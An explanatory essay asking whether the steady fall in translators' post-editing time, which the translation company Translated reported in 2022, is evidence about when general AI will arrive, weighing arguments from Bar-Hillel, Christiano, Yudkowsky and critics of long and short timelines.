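# Whether steady progress in machine translation is evidence about when general AI will arrive

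## The 2022 claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language to another. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1950s, and many professional translators now use it daily to produce drafts, which they check and correct. In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, released an analysis showing that the time this checking took had fallen along a nearly straight line over several years. The company interpreted the trend as a measure of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) in general is approaching human intelligence. This raises the question of whether steady progress on one applied task can show when general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will arrive.

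Marco Trombetti, a computer scientist who founded Translated in 1999 with the linguist Isabelle Andrieu, first showed the data in September 2022 in Orlando, at the conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA). The proceedings, AMTA's *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* (2022), list him as keynote speaker of the track for users and providers of the technology. In December, Translated published a long article, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, and a press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI Measured*. Translated sells both human translation and translation software, so it has a commercial interest in the field its figures describe.

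The analysis drew on about 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators. According to a technology news report, TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the translators took about 3.5 seconds per word to check and correct a machine translation in 2015 and about 2 seconds by the end of 2022, compared with about 1 second for a good colleague's work. If the time for machine translations keeps falling at the same rate, it will also reach 1 second per word.

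The date is calculated from the average rate of improvement, a fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the last second would take a little under five years. Translated wrote "about six years" in the press release and "the next several years" in the article. In *The Great Gap*, a feature for the trade magazine MultiLingual, Warner put the crossing at around 2028, and the company's head of content gave a margin of a year either way. Rounding alone could explain the spread, since the same calculation gives six and a half years if the 2022 average was really 2.2 seconds.

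Trombetti told TNW that he expected parity within the decade for the ten or so largest languages, in texts of average complexity. He said it had already happened in some specialised fields and might never happen for some rare languages.

### Post-editing and Time to Edit

In post-editing, a human translator checks a machine translation against the source sentence and corrects any errors. This is more efficient than translating from scratch, according to *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021). In that study, more than 30 professionals edited the output of 11 translation engines and, for comparison, a human translation.

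Translated has used one measure of this work since 2011, which it calls Time to Edit (TTE). The definition is short:

TTE = seconds spent checking and correcting a segment of text ÷ number of words in the source segment

Suppose the source sentence is "The committee will publish its report on Monday", which has eight words. The software translates this into Italian as "Il comitato pubblicherà il suo rapporto il lunedì". The last two words mean "every Monday", but the author meant a single Monday. The translator notices the error and deletes the "il" before "lunedì", spending 16 seconds on the sentence. The TTE is 16 ÷ 8, or 2 seconds per word, which matches the 2022 average. If the sentence had taken 28 seconds, the TTE would have been 3.5 seconds per word, the 2015 average. Translated averages the TTE over a very large number of segments, excluding several kinds, such as sentences that the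 translator did not change.

The example also shows why anyone would time translators instead of counting their corrections. The translator deleted only two letters, so a measure that counts changed characters would rate the draft as almost perfect, but the translator still had to work out what the author meant. Koponen, Aziz and colleagues, in *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort*, had already proposed measuring editing time because counts of edits cannot fully capture the mental effort that different kinds of error demand.

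TTE cannot fall to zero, because a translator has to read even a flawless draft before approving it. In *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, Warner explains that this is why a perfect translation still has a TTE of one second. The forecast is therefore about when the average TTE will reach one second. We can call this the parity point, when checking a machine translation takes no longer than checking a good colleague's.

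Translated has not been consistent about which human translation the machine must match. Its article compares the machine's draft with a colleague's translation that needs no editing. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, on the blog of its translation engine ModernMT, compares the draft with a colleague's translation that "may or may not require editing". The first target is stricter. Professionals make mistakes, so a machine could match their ordinary work even if its drafts took somewhat more than one second per word to check.

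Other researchers have defined parity without reference to time. A Microsoft team claimed in 2018 to have reached parity for Chinese and English. The team asked people to score machine and human translations, and defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores. A system could pass this test even if its output took longer to check than a human translation.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

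Much of the confusion about the claim comes from Translated's use of the word "singularity" for the parity point. The word already had other meanings, and the company switches between them in its own texts.

In its best-known sense, "singularity" means runaway self-improvement by machines. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could do the same. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this "intelligence explosion" as the core sense of the term. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not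 yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

Mathematicians use the word more strictly, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the strict sense applies. Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability, and suppose that capability feeds back into the speed of improvement:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *k* is a constant and *r* sets the strength of the feedback. If *r* is 0, capability grows in a straight line, because better systems don't speed up progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the singularity. Ord expects any real process to depart from the model before then. Translated's graph, by contrast, falls by about the same amount each year, towards a floor. It shows no sign of runaway growth, but doesn't rule it out, since editing time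 need not move in step with capability.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines general AI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the harder requirement, since a system that translates superbly but can do nothing else would not qualify. General AI also need not lead to runaway improvement in AI. Chalmers gives separate premises for reaching human-level AI, going beyond it, and going far beyond it, so a reader can accept the first and doubt the others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise describes self-improvement as one possible route from general AI to more capable AI. Self-improvement could even start before general AI arrives, as Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work.

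Translated's data concern the parity point, but its headline concerns AI as a whole. In a release of 20 December, Translated (2022) described singularity as "the point in time at which AI will equal human intelligence", which amounts to general AI. Two sentences later it narrowed the term to "the singularity in translation", and the forecast that followed was only about editing time.

In its press release, Translated linked translation to general AI by writing that many AI researchers believe solving translation to be "equivalent to producing Artificial General Intelligence". It named none of them. The article makes a weaker claim, that solving translation is "the closest thing" to producing general AI because language requires an accurate model of reality. ModernMT called translation a good proxy. If the two problems were equivalent, general AI would arrive when translation reached parity,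 which the graph puts at about 2028. If translation is just a proxy, the graph predicts only when translation will reach parity, and someone still has to show how closely progress in translation tracks progress toward general AI.

Trombetti distinguished two ideas when interviewed for MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*. He described singularity in AI as the point where machines are more intelligent than humans, and a "language singularity" as the point where a professional accepts a machine's suggestion as if another professional had written it. Press coverage was less careful. PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* presented the forecast as one about technology that replicates itself uncontrollably, but the editing records contain no evidence about that.

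### The generations of machine translation

Machine translation has changed methods several times. Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration in 1954, using hand-written rules. Warner recounts that the system's makers expected to perfect Russian–English translation within five years. Around 1990, IBM researchers turned to statistical systems, which learn likely translations from large collections of human translations. Recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word while retaining information about earlier words, followed in 2014, and Google began moving its public service to them in 2016. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network that relates all the words of a passage to one another at once. Large language models are mostly Transformers trained on huge amounts of general text, and translation is one of their many abilities.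 OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best-known product built on such a model, came out in November 2022, weeks before Translated's article. Translated's records begin with Google's statistical engine in 2015 and 2016, continue with Google's neural engine, and then switch to the ModernMT engine, which Translated introduced in 2018. They therefore cover the change from statistical to neural translation but almost nothing of the period in which large language models became everyday tools.

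### Timelines and evidence

A forecast of when general AI will arrive is called a timeline. Many people state theirs as a single date. Chalmers collected several: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once expected a singularity by 2021 (he later withdrew the estimate), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. A single date doesn't show how confident the forecaster is or what he would say if it passed. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a probability of somewhat over one half before 2100. Together, those statements give a rough probability distribution, with a small share before 2040, a larger one over the following sixty years, and the rest later or never. A forecaster who states a timeline this way can adjust it by degrees in response to news, moving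 probability from later years to earlier ones or back.

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable when the first is true than when the second is. For example, pneumonia and bad colds both usually cause a cough, so a cough does little to help a doctor tell them apart. A shadow on a chest X-ray fits pneumonia equally well, but it helps a lot because colds rarely cause one.

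The same test applies to the editing times. Take two hypotheses, that general AI arrives before 2035 and that it does not arrive until after 2060. The falling line is surely what one would expect under the first. But if a translation company would very probably have recorded much the same line under the second, the line is almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true. A large data set makes the line itself more certain without making it better evidence about general AI.

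The strength of the evidence also depends on which hypotheses are being compared. One hypothesis might be that machine translation will reach the parity point by about 2030, and another that it stalled some years ago. The graph is strong evidence for the first over the second, because seven years of falling editing times would be very surprising if the technology had stalled. The comparison is harder for general AI, because it depends on how likely translations would be to improve steadily even if general AI were still far off.

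## The case that translation progress is a sign of general AI

Translated and its staff have given three arguments for reading the line as a sign of general AI: translation needs knowledge of the world, the line reflects exponentially growing resources, and editing times from paid work are hard to fake. Another argument, about gradual progress, comes from a 2021 debate between two AI researchers, a year before the company showed its data.

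### Knowledge of the world

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1950s, thought good translators rely on much more than their knowledge of two languages. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he listed what translating a novel requires, including some knowledge of the author's life and culture, a grasp of the society in the story, and imagination. Six years later, he argued that translating a sentence from a nursery story could be just as demanding.

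Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave a short passage about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The passage continues, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into French has to choose, because a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*. Readers of English choose the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel argued that they can do this because they know roughly how big these things are. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, and neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains that fact.

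Many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected context to settle the meaning of ambiguous words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research, had suggested that a machine could work out what an ambiguous word meant by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the surrounding words. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that works out the meaning of "pen" from its neighbours will choose the writing tool both times, which is wrong for the second sentence.

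Bar-Hillel's colleagues then proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which was hopeless because the number of facts people know is infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment.

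Unlike Translated, Bar-Hillel used the example to argue that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable for the foreseeable future and that human post-editors would still be needed. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He reasoned that high-quality translation requires general knowledge of the world and that machines cannot have such knowledge. People who see translation as a sign of general AI accept the first premise but reject the second. They argue that a machine that translates well must have acquired knowledge of the world, so improving translations are a sign that machines are acquiring it.

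In the 1980s Fanya Montalvo named the same idea "AI-complete", by analogy with "NP-complete" problems in computer science. Mathematicians have proved that an efficient method for any one NP-complete problem would provide an efficient method for all of them, because each can be converted into any other. Similarly, solving an AI-complete problem is supposed to require solving AI as a whole. ModernMT says it chose translation as a proxy because many experts consider it AI-complete, since it demands a deep understanding of context. By this reasoning, progress in translation can mean that general AI is closer.

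AI-completeness is only loosely analogous to NP-completeness. Nobody has shown how to convert other problems, such as designing an experiment, into translation problems, so the claim that translation is AI-complete is a conjecture about its difficulty. The conjecture also applies only to full solutions. Scheduling software handles many everyday cases of NP-complete problems well, although nobody has found an efficient method for every case. A translation engine could likewise improve a great deal on ordinary sentences without improving on those that need general knowledge. Large language models have made Bar-Hillel's second premise look much weaker than it did in 1960. But anyone who doubts that these models amount to general AI has to conclude either that they have not fully solved translation or that translation was never AI-complete.

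The strength of the evidence from editing times depends heavily on how common the hard sentences are. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea, and he was ready to believe that some whole articles contained none. Suppose that one sentence in 200 contains an ambiguity like "pen", and that correcting the mistake takes the translator 20 extra seconds in a ten-word sentence. That adds 2 seconds per word for that sentence but only 0.01 seconds per word to the overall average. The average could then fall from 3.5 seconds to 2, and almost all the way to 1, even if the machine learned nothing about boxes and playpens. If such sentences are common, a low average is much better evidence of world knowledge.

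Testing the hard sentences on their own is more direct, and researchers have built benchmarks for this. *CRoW* (2023), a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, includes incorrect translations that violate some piece of common-sense knowledge, which human annotators had to identify. Some of its items depend on what the pronoun "it" refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, a French translator has to write *il* if "it" is the trophy and *elle* if it is the suitcase. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) cites a study of common-sense reasoning in neural translation that has Bar-Hillel's sentence in its title. Progress on items like these would support the world-knowledge argument better than a rising average score over all kinds of text.

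### Exponentially growing inputs

Translated was surprised that the line was so straight. Its "initial hypothesis" was that each unit of progress takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and that developers have had exponentially more resources to use. It named three inputs and gave a figure for each. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Input | Figure given by Translated | Growth per year | Growth over seven years |
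|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Doubles every two years | 41% | 11-fold |
| Data | Number of words translated grows by 6.2% a year, according to the research firm Nimdzi Insights | 6.2% | 1.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 44-fold improvement in the computation needed for training, 2012–2019, according to OpenAI | 72% | 44-fold |

A simple formula shows how such inputs could produce a straight line. Let *T* be the editing time per word and *R* the resources, and suppose that every doubling of resources reduces the editing time by the same amount, *b*:

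*T* = *a* − *b* log₂ *R*

If *R* doubles at regular intervals, its base-2 logarithm rises by one in each interval and *T* falls by *b*. Each fall of *b* takes twice as large an increase in *R* as the one before, but the increases in *R* also double from one interval to the next, so *T* falls at a constant rate.

Translated's figures allow a rough estimate of *b*. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency multiply, because halving the computation an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Together they grow about 500-fold in seven years, which is nine doublings. Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds over that period, so each doubling reduced it by about a sixth of a second. Removing the remaining second would take six more doublings, or about 64 times the resources. At the same rate of growth, this would take a little under five years, which matches a straight-line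 extrapolation of editing time.

This is only an illustration, since it leaves out training data and assumes that efficiency kept improving after 2019 as it had before. The figures also describe the industry as a whole, and the company did not report how much computing power or data its own engines used. Data is the input most likely to limit progress. The number of words translated grew by only about half in seven years, so if engines ran short of good human translations to learn from, faster chips might not make up for the shortage.

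The hypothesis gives a reason to expect the line to continue, because progress depends only on the inputs continuing to multiply, not on a lucky discovery in translation. It also implies that the line would bend if resources began to grow by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the last, and the editing time would level off.

Bar-Hillel had already warned of the "80% fallacy", the belief that once a machine has come 80% of the way, finishing takes only a quarter of the effort so far. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to remain out of reach whatever the effort. Translated agrees with him that progress gets harder. Multiplying resources can make up for that, but they don't help if some errors can't be fixed by any amount of computing.

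This argument also connects translation to general AI without depending on AI-completeness. Faster chips and more efficient algorithms benefit every kind of machine learning, not just translation. ModernMT quotes Trombetti as saying that its engine and ChatGPT "are made of the same DNA". If shared inputs drive the trend in translation, the trend is indirect evidence that those inputs are still growing and still producing gains, and one would expect other abilities to improve as well. They need not improve at the same rate, since doubling resources may help a lot on one task and very little on another.

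ModernMT attributes much of the improvement to the corrections that translators feed back into its engine every day and to Translated's efficient way of working, rather than to shared inputs. It adds that public engines cannot easily match the resulting rate of improvement. This weakens the connection to general AI, because an advantage that other engines cannot easily match is little evidence about AI elsewhere. Translated separately attributed the smoothness of the line to translators switching gradually to new models.

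### Measurement in paid work

ModernMT concedes that the history of machine translation is "filled with empty promises", so it matters whether the improvement was real. Its main example is Google's 2016 claim to have come close to human quality. By ModernMT's account, that claim rested on about 200 sentences and the opinions of amateur translators. The sentences came from news articles, so they revealed little about how well the system translated contracts or technical manuals, and amateurs may overlook errors that a professional would catch.

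Developers also use automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. ModernMT objects that these scores often rest on around 500 sentences, vary with the choice of sentences, and can be gamed. A team can game a score without being dishonest, by trying fifty versions of its engine and keeping the one that scores best on a public test. This selects partly for quality and partly for luck with those particular sentences. If the team does this for years, its score will rise faster than its translations improve.

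Time to Edit is much harder to inflate in this way. The sentences are whatever customers send, so developers cannot tune an engine to them in advance. The translators also have a financial reason to edit efficiently, because Translated pays its freelancers for the words the machine has processed as well as for those they translate themselves, and they earn less per hour if they spend longer than necessary on a draft.

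Translators who rush also risk losing future jobs. Translated chooses translators for each job with a ranking system called T-Rank, which uses more than 30 factors, including the quality of their past work. By the company's count, machine output contains about 50 errors per thousand words, and about 10 after a top translator has reviewed it. Someone who approved drafts without reading them would therefore deliver noticeably worse work. Translated reports that the error rate of delivered translations did not change significantly while editing times fell. If that is right, translators did not get faster simply by becoming careless.

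The size of the sample also helps, because one translator's coffee break or one badly written contract makes no difference to an average over 2 billion edits. But a large sample can't remove errors that push every measurement in the same direction, and Translated alone decided which jobs to include. Its measure is well protected against developers tuning their engines to a test, which is the main weakness of public benchmarks, but less so against the company's own choices.

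### Gradual progress as a warning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI will transform the world gradually. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so people would see the change coming. He gives a sudden transformation a probability of about one third.

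Christiano's main reason for expecting smooth progress is that someone who can build an impressive machine today could probably have built a slightly worse one a year ago, and that one would already have been useful. Competition strengthens the effect. When a product is profitable and many companies are working on it, they find the easy improvements quickly, and the remaining improvements are small. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher in the debate, explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in quantities that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in those that hardly anyone is working on, such as the height reached by the first aeroplanes.

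Translators save money when they spend less time editing machine translations, and translation companies compete to reduce that time. On a gradualist view, the steady fall in editing time is what progress in AI normally looks like, and more demanding kinds of work should follow a similar path. On this view, a society that saw machines approach professional quality in translation over a decade would have some warning before machines did the same in law or engineering. Christiano did not make this argument about Translated's data, and he has not endorsed the company's forecast.

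Christiano discussed machine translation in an online conversation in September 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects general AI to arrive much more abruptly than Christiano does. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than spending four times as much on computation. Yudkowsky asked whether the Transformer fit that expectation when it came out in 2017. From the translation gains reported in the Transformer paper, Christiano estimated that it was equivalent to about 100 times the computation for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He acknowledged that both were well above four and counted them as evidence against his view.

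Christiano kept the view, because it predicts that such jumps become rarer as a field grows. He said he would be surprised to see another tenfold gain in machine translation, meaning a new method that matches the best existing results with a tenth of the computation. If Google's sister laboratory DeepMind beat Google's own researchers by that much within a year, he would consider it significant evidence against his view. He also cautioned that he knew very little about machine translation. In a related exchange, he guessed that the technology was worth about $100 million a year and that this value would grow each year by a factor closer to two than to ten.

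Yudkowsky expected more jumps like the Transformer because, in his view, techniques run out of room for improvement and someone then has to find a new one. He thought machine translation might well suddenly start to handle kinds of text it could not handle before. The Transformer was a less certain example than either of them had assumed. A reader who recalculated the gain from the original paper got estimates from no speed-up to more than 300-fold, depending on the method, and the estimates for French and German were very far apart.

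Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that a smooth curve may not be much use as a warning. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year on some scale like IQ. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. The trend is equally steady in both years, but someone who had seen only the first could not predict the effects of the second. Yudkowsky added that when people can game a measure, its trend often continues even after it stops reflecting what it is supposed to measure. That is less of a worry for editing times than for most benchmarks.

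The two men would probably have mostly agreed about Translated's line itself. Yudkowsky remarked that both would predict the near future by extending whatever straight lines they could find. He was even willing to trust a steady graph further ahead if people knew exactly what a threshold on it meant and the threshold was close compared with the length of the graph so far. As a forecast about translation, the parity point roughly meets these conditions, since it has a fairly clear meaning and lay about five years beyond seven years of data. But nobody knows which point on the graph would correspond to general AI, or whether any point would.

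## The case that it says little, or points to slower progress

Critics of Translated's interpretation make two different objections. Some think the falling line is almost no evidence about general AI, because a machine can become good at translation without becoming good at much else. Others think translation is a useful guide and that its history suggests general AI is far off, since people still earn a living as translators after seventy years of research. It is hard to hold both views fully, because if translation is no guide to general AI, the survival of human translators can't show that general AI is far off.

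### The precedent of chess

Chess is the standard example of a task that seemed to need general intelligence but didn't. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon hoped that a good chess program would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems" of greater importance, including translating between languages.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves and scoring the positions they led to. This works because the rules of chess are exact, so a computer can calculate the result of any move, and because every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw. Translation has no exact rules for which versions of a sentence are acceptable, and no clear result like checkmate to show that a program has found the best one. Translation engines improved by learning from human translations, and Deep Blue's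 methods helped them very little.

Computer chess ratings rose for decades, eventually to superhuman levels, without showing when general AI would arrive. Sceptics suspect that Translated is mistaken in reading its graph of editing times as a countdown to general AI. The translation engines behind that graph were also specialised, and could not plan a project or write a program. Translated argues that translation requires knowledge of the world, but people once had equally plausible reasons for thinking that chess required general intelligence.

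The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that the hardest remaining problems limit what AI can do for the economy, which is another reason to discount success at one task. If an engineer spends one day a month translating manuals and nineteen designing and testing machines, perfect translation software saves her only one day a month. How soon a machine can do her whole job depends on when it can do the work of the other nineteen days, and the editing times contain no information about that.

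However, a task can be informative without being sufficient for general AI. A system that matches educated people at every task must be able to translate, so if translation had stalled in 2015, that would have been a reason to expect general AI later. Steady progress must then be a reason to expect it at least slightly sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2035. She thinks translation is 80% likely to keep improving, and she would lower her forecast to 10% if it stalled. To be consistent, she has to raise her forecast to 22.5% if translation improves, because 0.8 × 22.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 20%. The increase is small because she already expected translation to improve.

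The comparison with chess also has a weakness. Programmers designed chess programs to win at chess, whereas developers want large language models to be useful for many tasks. A language model's progress in translation is therefore better evidence about general ability than a specialised engine's. This strengthens the case for using translation as a guide from about 2022 onwards, but it adds little support for a graph based almost entirely on specialised engines.

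### Improvement that gets harder

Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear*, an article from another translation company, disputes the extrapolation itself. Its writer had seen Trombetti present the graph at SlatorCon, an industry conference, and called the straight-line forecast "definitely incorrect". He argued that the cost of improving an AI system grows exponentially as developers try to halve its error rate, so progress should slow and translation may never reach the parity point.

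The company supported this with its own experiment. It fine-tuned a small translation model, Marian, and a very large one from Meta, training both further on additional text. It then scored their translations with hLEPOR, an automatic metric similar to BLEU, on which 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the scores and the company's figures for the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in each model.

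| Model | Parameters | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | 7.6 million | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Meta's WMT21 model | 4.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.60 |

On these figures, a model about 600 times larger scored only 0.11 higher. Fine-tuning the small model raised its score by slightly more than that, bringing it level with the large model without fine-tuning. This fits the claim that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to improve translations. But two models are too few to show how scores change with size, and there is no known way to convert a gain of 0.11 on hLEPOR into seconds of editing saved.

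Logrus Global and Translated agree on more than the article suggests, since Translated also supposed that progress gets exponentially more expensive. Its line stays straight if every doubling of resources removes the same number of seconds. On the most natural reading of Logrus Global's argument, every doubling instead removes the same fraction of the errors that remain. Let *E* be the editing time above the one-second minimum, and *R* the resources:

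*E* = *cR*^(−*p*)

Here *c* and *p* are positive constants. If *R* grows by the same factor every year, *E* shrinks by the same fraction every year. Between 2015 and the end of 2022, *E* fell 60%, from 2.5 seconds to 1 second. At that rate, it would fall to 0.4 seconds by the end of 2029, for an average of 1.4 seconds per word. After another seven years the average would be 1.16 seconds, and it would keep approaching one second without reaching it.

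This objection matters only if the machine has to match a flawless translation. If the target is a colleague's ordinary translation, and checking that takes 1.2 seconds per word, the slowing curve reaches that level around 2035. The slowdown then delays parity by several years but doesn't prevent it.

The writer admitted that many different curves could extend the same data, yet he was certain that the right one was not a straight line. He based this on experience with AI models in general, not on the editing times, which had fallen at a steady rate for seven years. He may still be right about the years ahead. His argument is mainly about when translation will reach parity, and it bears on general AI only if other abilities also become harder to improve in the same way. In that case, it would favour longer timelines generally.

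### Trends that reach the public

This trend may also be well known partly because it is straight. Suppose that 200 companies using AI each keep ten measures of how well it works. Most of the 2,000 graphs will have jumps, plateaus and reversals, but a few will look almost straight over any seven-year period, partly by luck. Companies have more reason to publicise the straight graphs, because they can extend them to predict a date. The public then sees those graphs and may take them for a law of progress.

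Translated's commercial interest makes this selection more likely. Calling the parity point "singularity" attracted technology reporters who would probably have ignored a report on editing speeds.

The objection about selection casts doubt on how straight the line is much more than on the fall itself. Luck can make a trend look smoother, but it is a poor explanation for a drop from 3.5 seconds to 2 across billions of edits. Translated had also used Time to Edit for years before it had a striking graph to show, so it did not invent the measure to fit the conclusion. Selection does weaken the inference that the line will stay straight because it has been straight so far, and the projected date of parity depends on that inference.

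### Steady progress as a sign of distance

Some people who treat progress in narrow tasks as evidence think a steady trend suggests a longer wait. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argues that if general AI were ten years away, we would constantly see ground-breaking results, such as a program that trains on a single game and then plays many others well. The essay describes actual progress as ordinary, like the gradual rise in the top speed of cars, and puts the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than 1–2%. By this reasoning, a fall in editing time of about 0.2 seconds a year is what we would expect if general AI were still far off.

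A reader replied that usefulness can jump even when the line on a chart is straight, because a system that almost works is much less valuable than one that works. He gave machine translation as a probable example. Cutting the time from 3.3 seconds per word to 3.1 makes a translator slightly faster, but cutting it from 1.3 to 1.1 might persuade a client to stop paying for a check at all.

Large language models can translate, write programs and summarise contracts without separate training for each, which is at least close to the transfer between tasks that the essay's 2018 test required. The essay's ten-year forecast runs until late 2028 and could still prove correct. But its main evidence was the absence of breakthroughs, and that evidence is now much weaker.

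### Translators who still have work

The most direct argument from translation to long timelines is that the job suits AI well, yet machines still haven't replaced translators. The input and output are both text, and human translators have produced a vast number of examples to learn from. The work needs no robot, and translators can deliver it over the internet. Researchers have also worked on it for longer than on almost any other use of computers. If machines still haven't replaced translators under these conditions, they should take much longer to replace managers, nurses or scientists.

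One sceptic predicted in April 2025 that general AI will not exist at the start of 2030, partly because AI could not yet replace human translators or take over the other jobs it seems best suited to. He proposed judging AI by whether it makes money for its users by replacing human labour, because a high test score may reflect only a narrow skill. He thought progress by that standard had been slow.

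*How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, offers much support for the factual part of this argument. By then, translators had competed with neural translation for more than five years. Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm translates video games, told him that people had been predicting the end of the profession for ten years. Lee concluded that automation is gradual and that job losses in other professions would probably also happen over decades. He was writing about how much time workers have to adapt and did not predict when general AI would arrive.

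Some of the reasons Lee found concern what machines could do. A Spanish legal translator, Barbara Leon, told him that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, which means trust in the sense of confidence. She said there were 20 or 30 ways to translate the legal concept, and choosing among them takes knowledge of American law, Spanish law and the document itself. Eybert-Guillon often receives a single word or short phrase to translate. To find out what it refers to, he may play an unreleased version of the game or question its developers. The translation software and chatbots of 2023 could do neither. Noticing that information is missing and finding it is useful in almost any job, so this weakness was some evidence that general AI was not close.

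Translators would stay employed for other reasons even if the software were excellent. Some courts and government agencies require a human expert to sign off on a translation. A mistake in a contract can be very expensive, so a client may pay a professional to check the draft even when it is probably correct.

Lower prices also increase demand. According to Lee, a machine draft checked by a human costs about 60% as much as an ordinary human translation, and many customers use the saving to have more text translated. Suppose a client spends $1,000 a month on 10,000 words. At 60% of the price, the same budget buys about 16,700 words. If checking also takes 60% as long per word as translating from scratch, translators work the same number of hours as before, so the number of jobs doesn't change even though each word takes 40% less labour.

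Employment is therefore a poor measure of ability, which weakens the argument from translators. The argument still has some force against very short timelines. General AI in the full sense would find out which kind of trust a document meant or what an item in a game was for, so Lee's cases showed that the systems of 2023 fell short of it, though not by how much.

Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* makes a related case without relying on any single profession. It extrapolates the obvious trends in AI's economic impact to the full automation of remote work in around a decade, but predicts that those trends will slow and gives a median estimate of about 20 years. Most translators work remotely, so the forecast includes them, but the date also depends on all the other remote jobs.

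### Deployment lag and generality

Matthew Barnett, who later worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in a 2021 essay for expecting long timelines because technologies take a long time to spread, people overestimate how general AI systems are, and regulation would slow AI, as it had slowed nuclear power. He found it hard to see how AI could transform the world within 50 years.

His first reason was deployment lag, the time between when a system becomes available and when it is widely used. Most technologies take decades after their invention to have a wide effect. *Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)* describes how this happened with electricity. A factory owner gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the flow of materials,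 which meant replacing much of the equipment.

Critics replied that general AI would be different, because software can spread over the internet in moments and an AI that could do every part of a human job would not need a redesigned workplace. One critic compared it to a highly skilled immigrant, who can find work within weeks because employers already have jobs for people. This reply is strongest for fully general AI, but less capable systems arrive first and fit less neatly into existing jobs. With post-editing, for example, translators and their clients had to develop new ways of working and new prices for drafts that were good but unreliable.

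Slow adoption can also delay AI development. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that self-driving cars took so long partly because developers needed trials on real roads to collect data for the next version. Translated's engine likewise learns from corrections that translators make on paid jobs. If AI has to learn most professions this way, it will advance only as fast as it is deployed. If developers can make most of the progress in the lab, slow adoption will delay the effects of general AI much more than its arrival.

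Barnett was forecasting those effects. Years of slow adoption belong in a timeline for when AI will change the economy, but not in one for when a machine will first be able to do most intellectual work. The fact that translators still have jobs is therefore weaker evidence about when machines will gain that ability.

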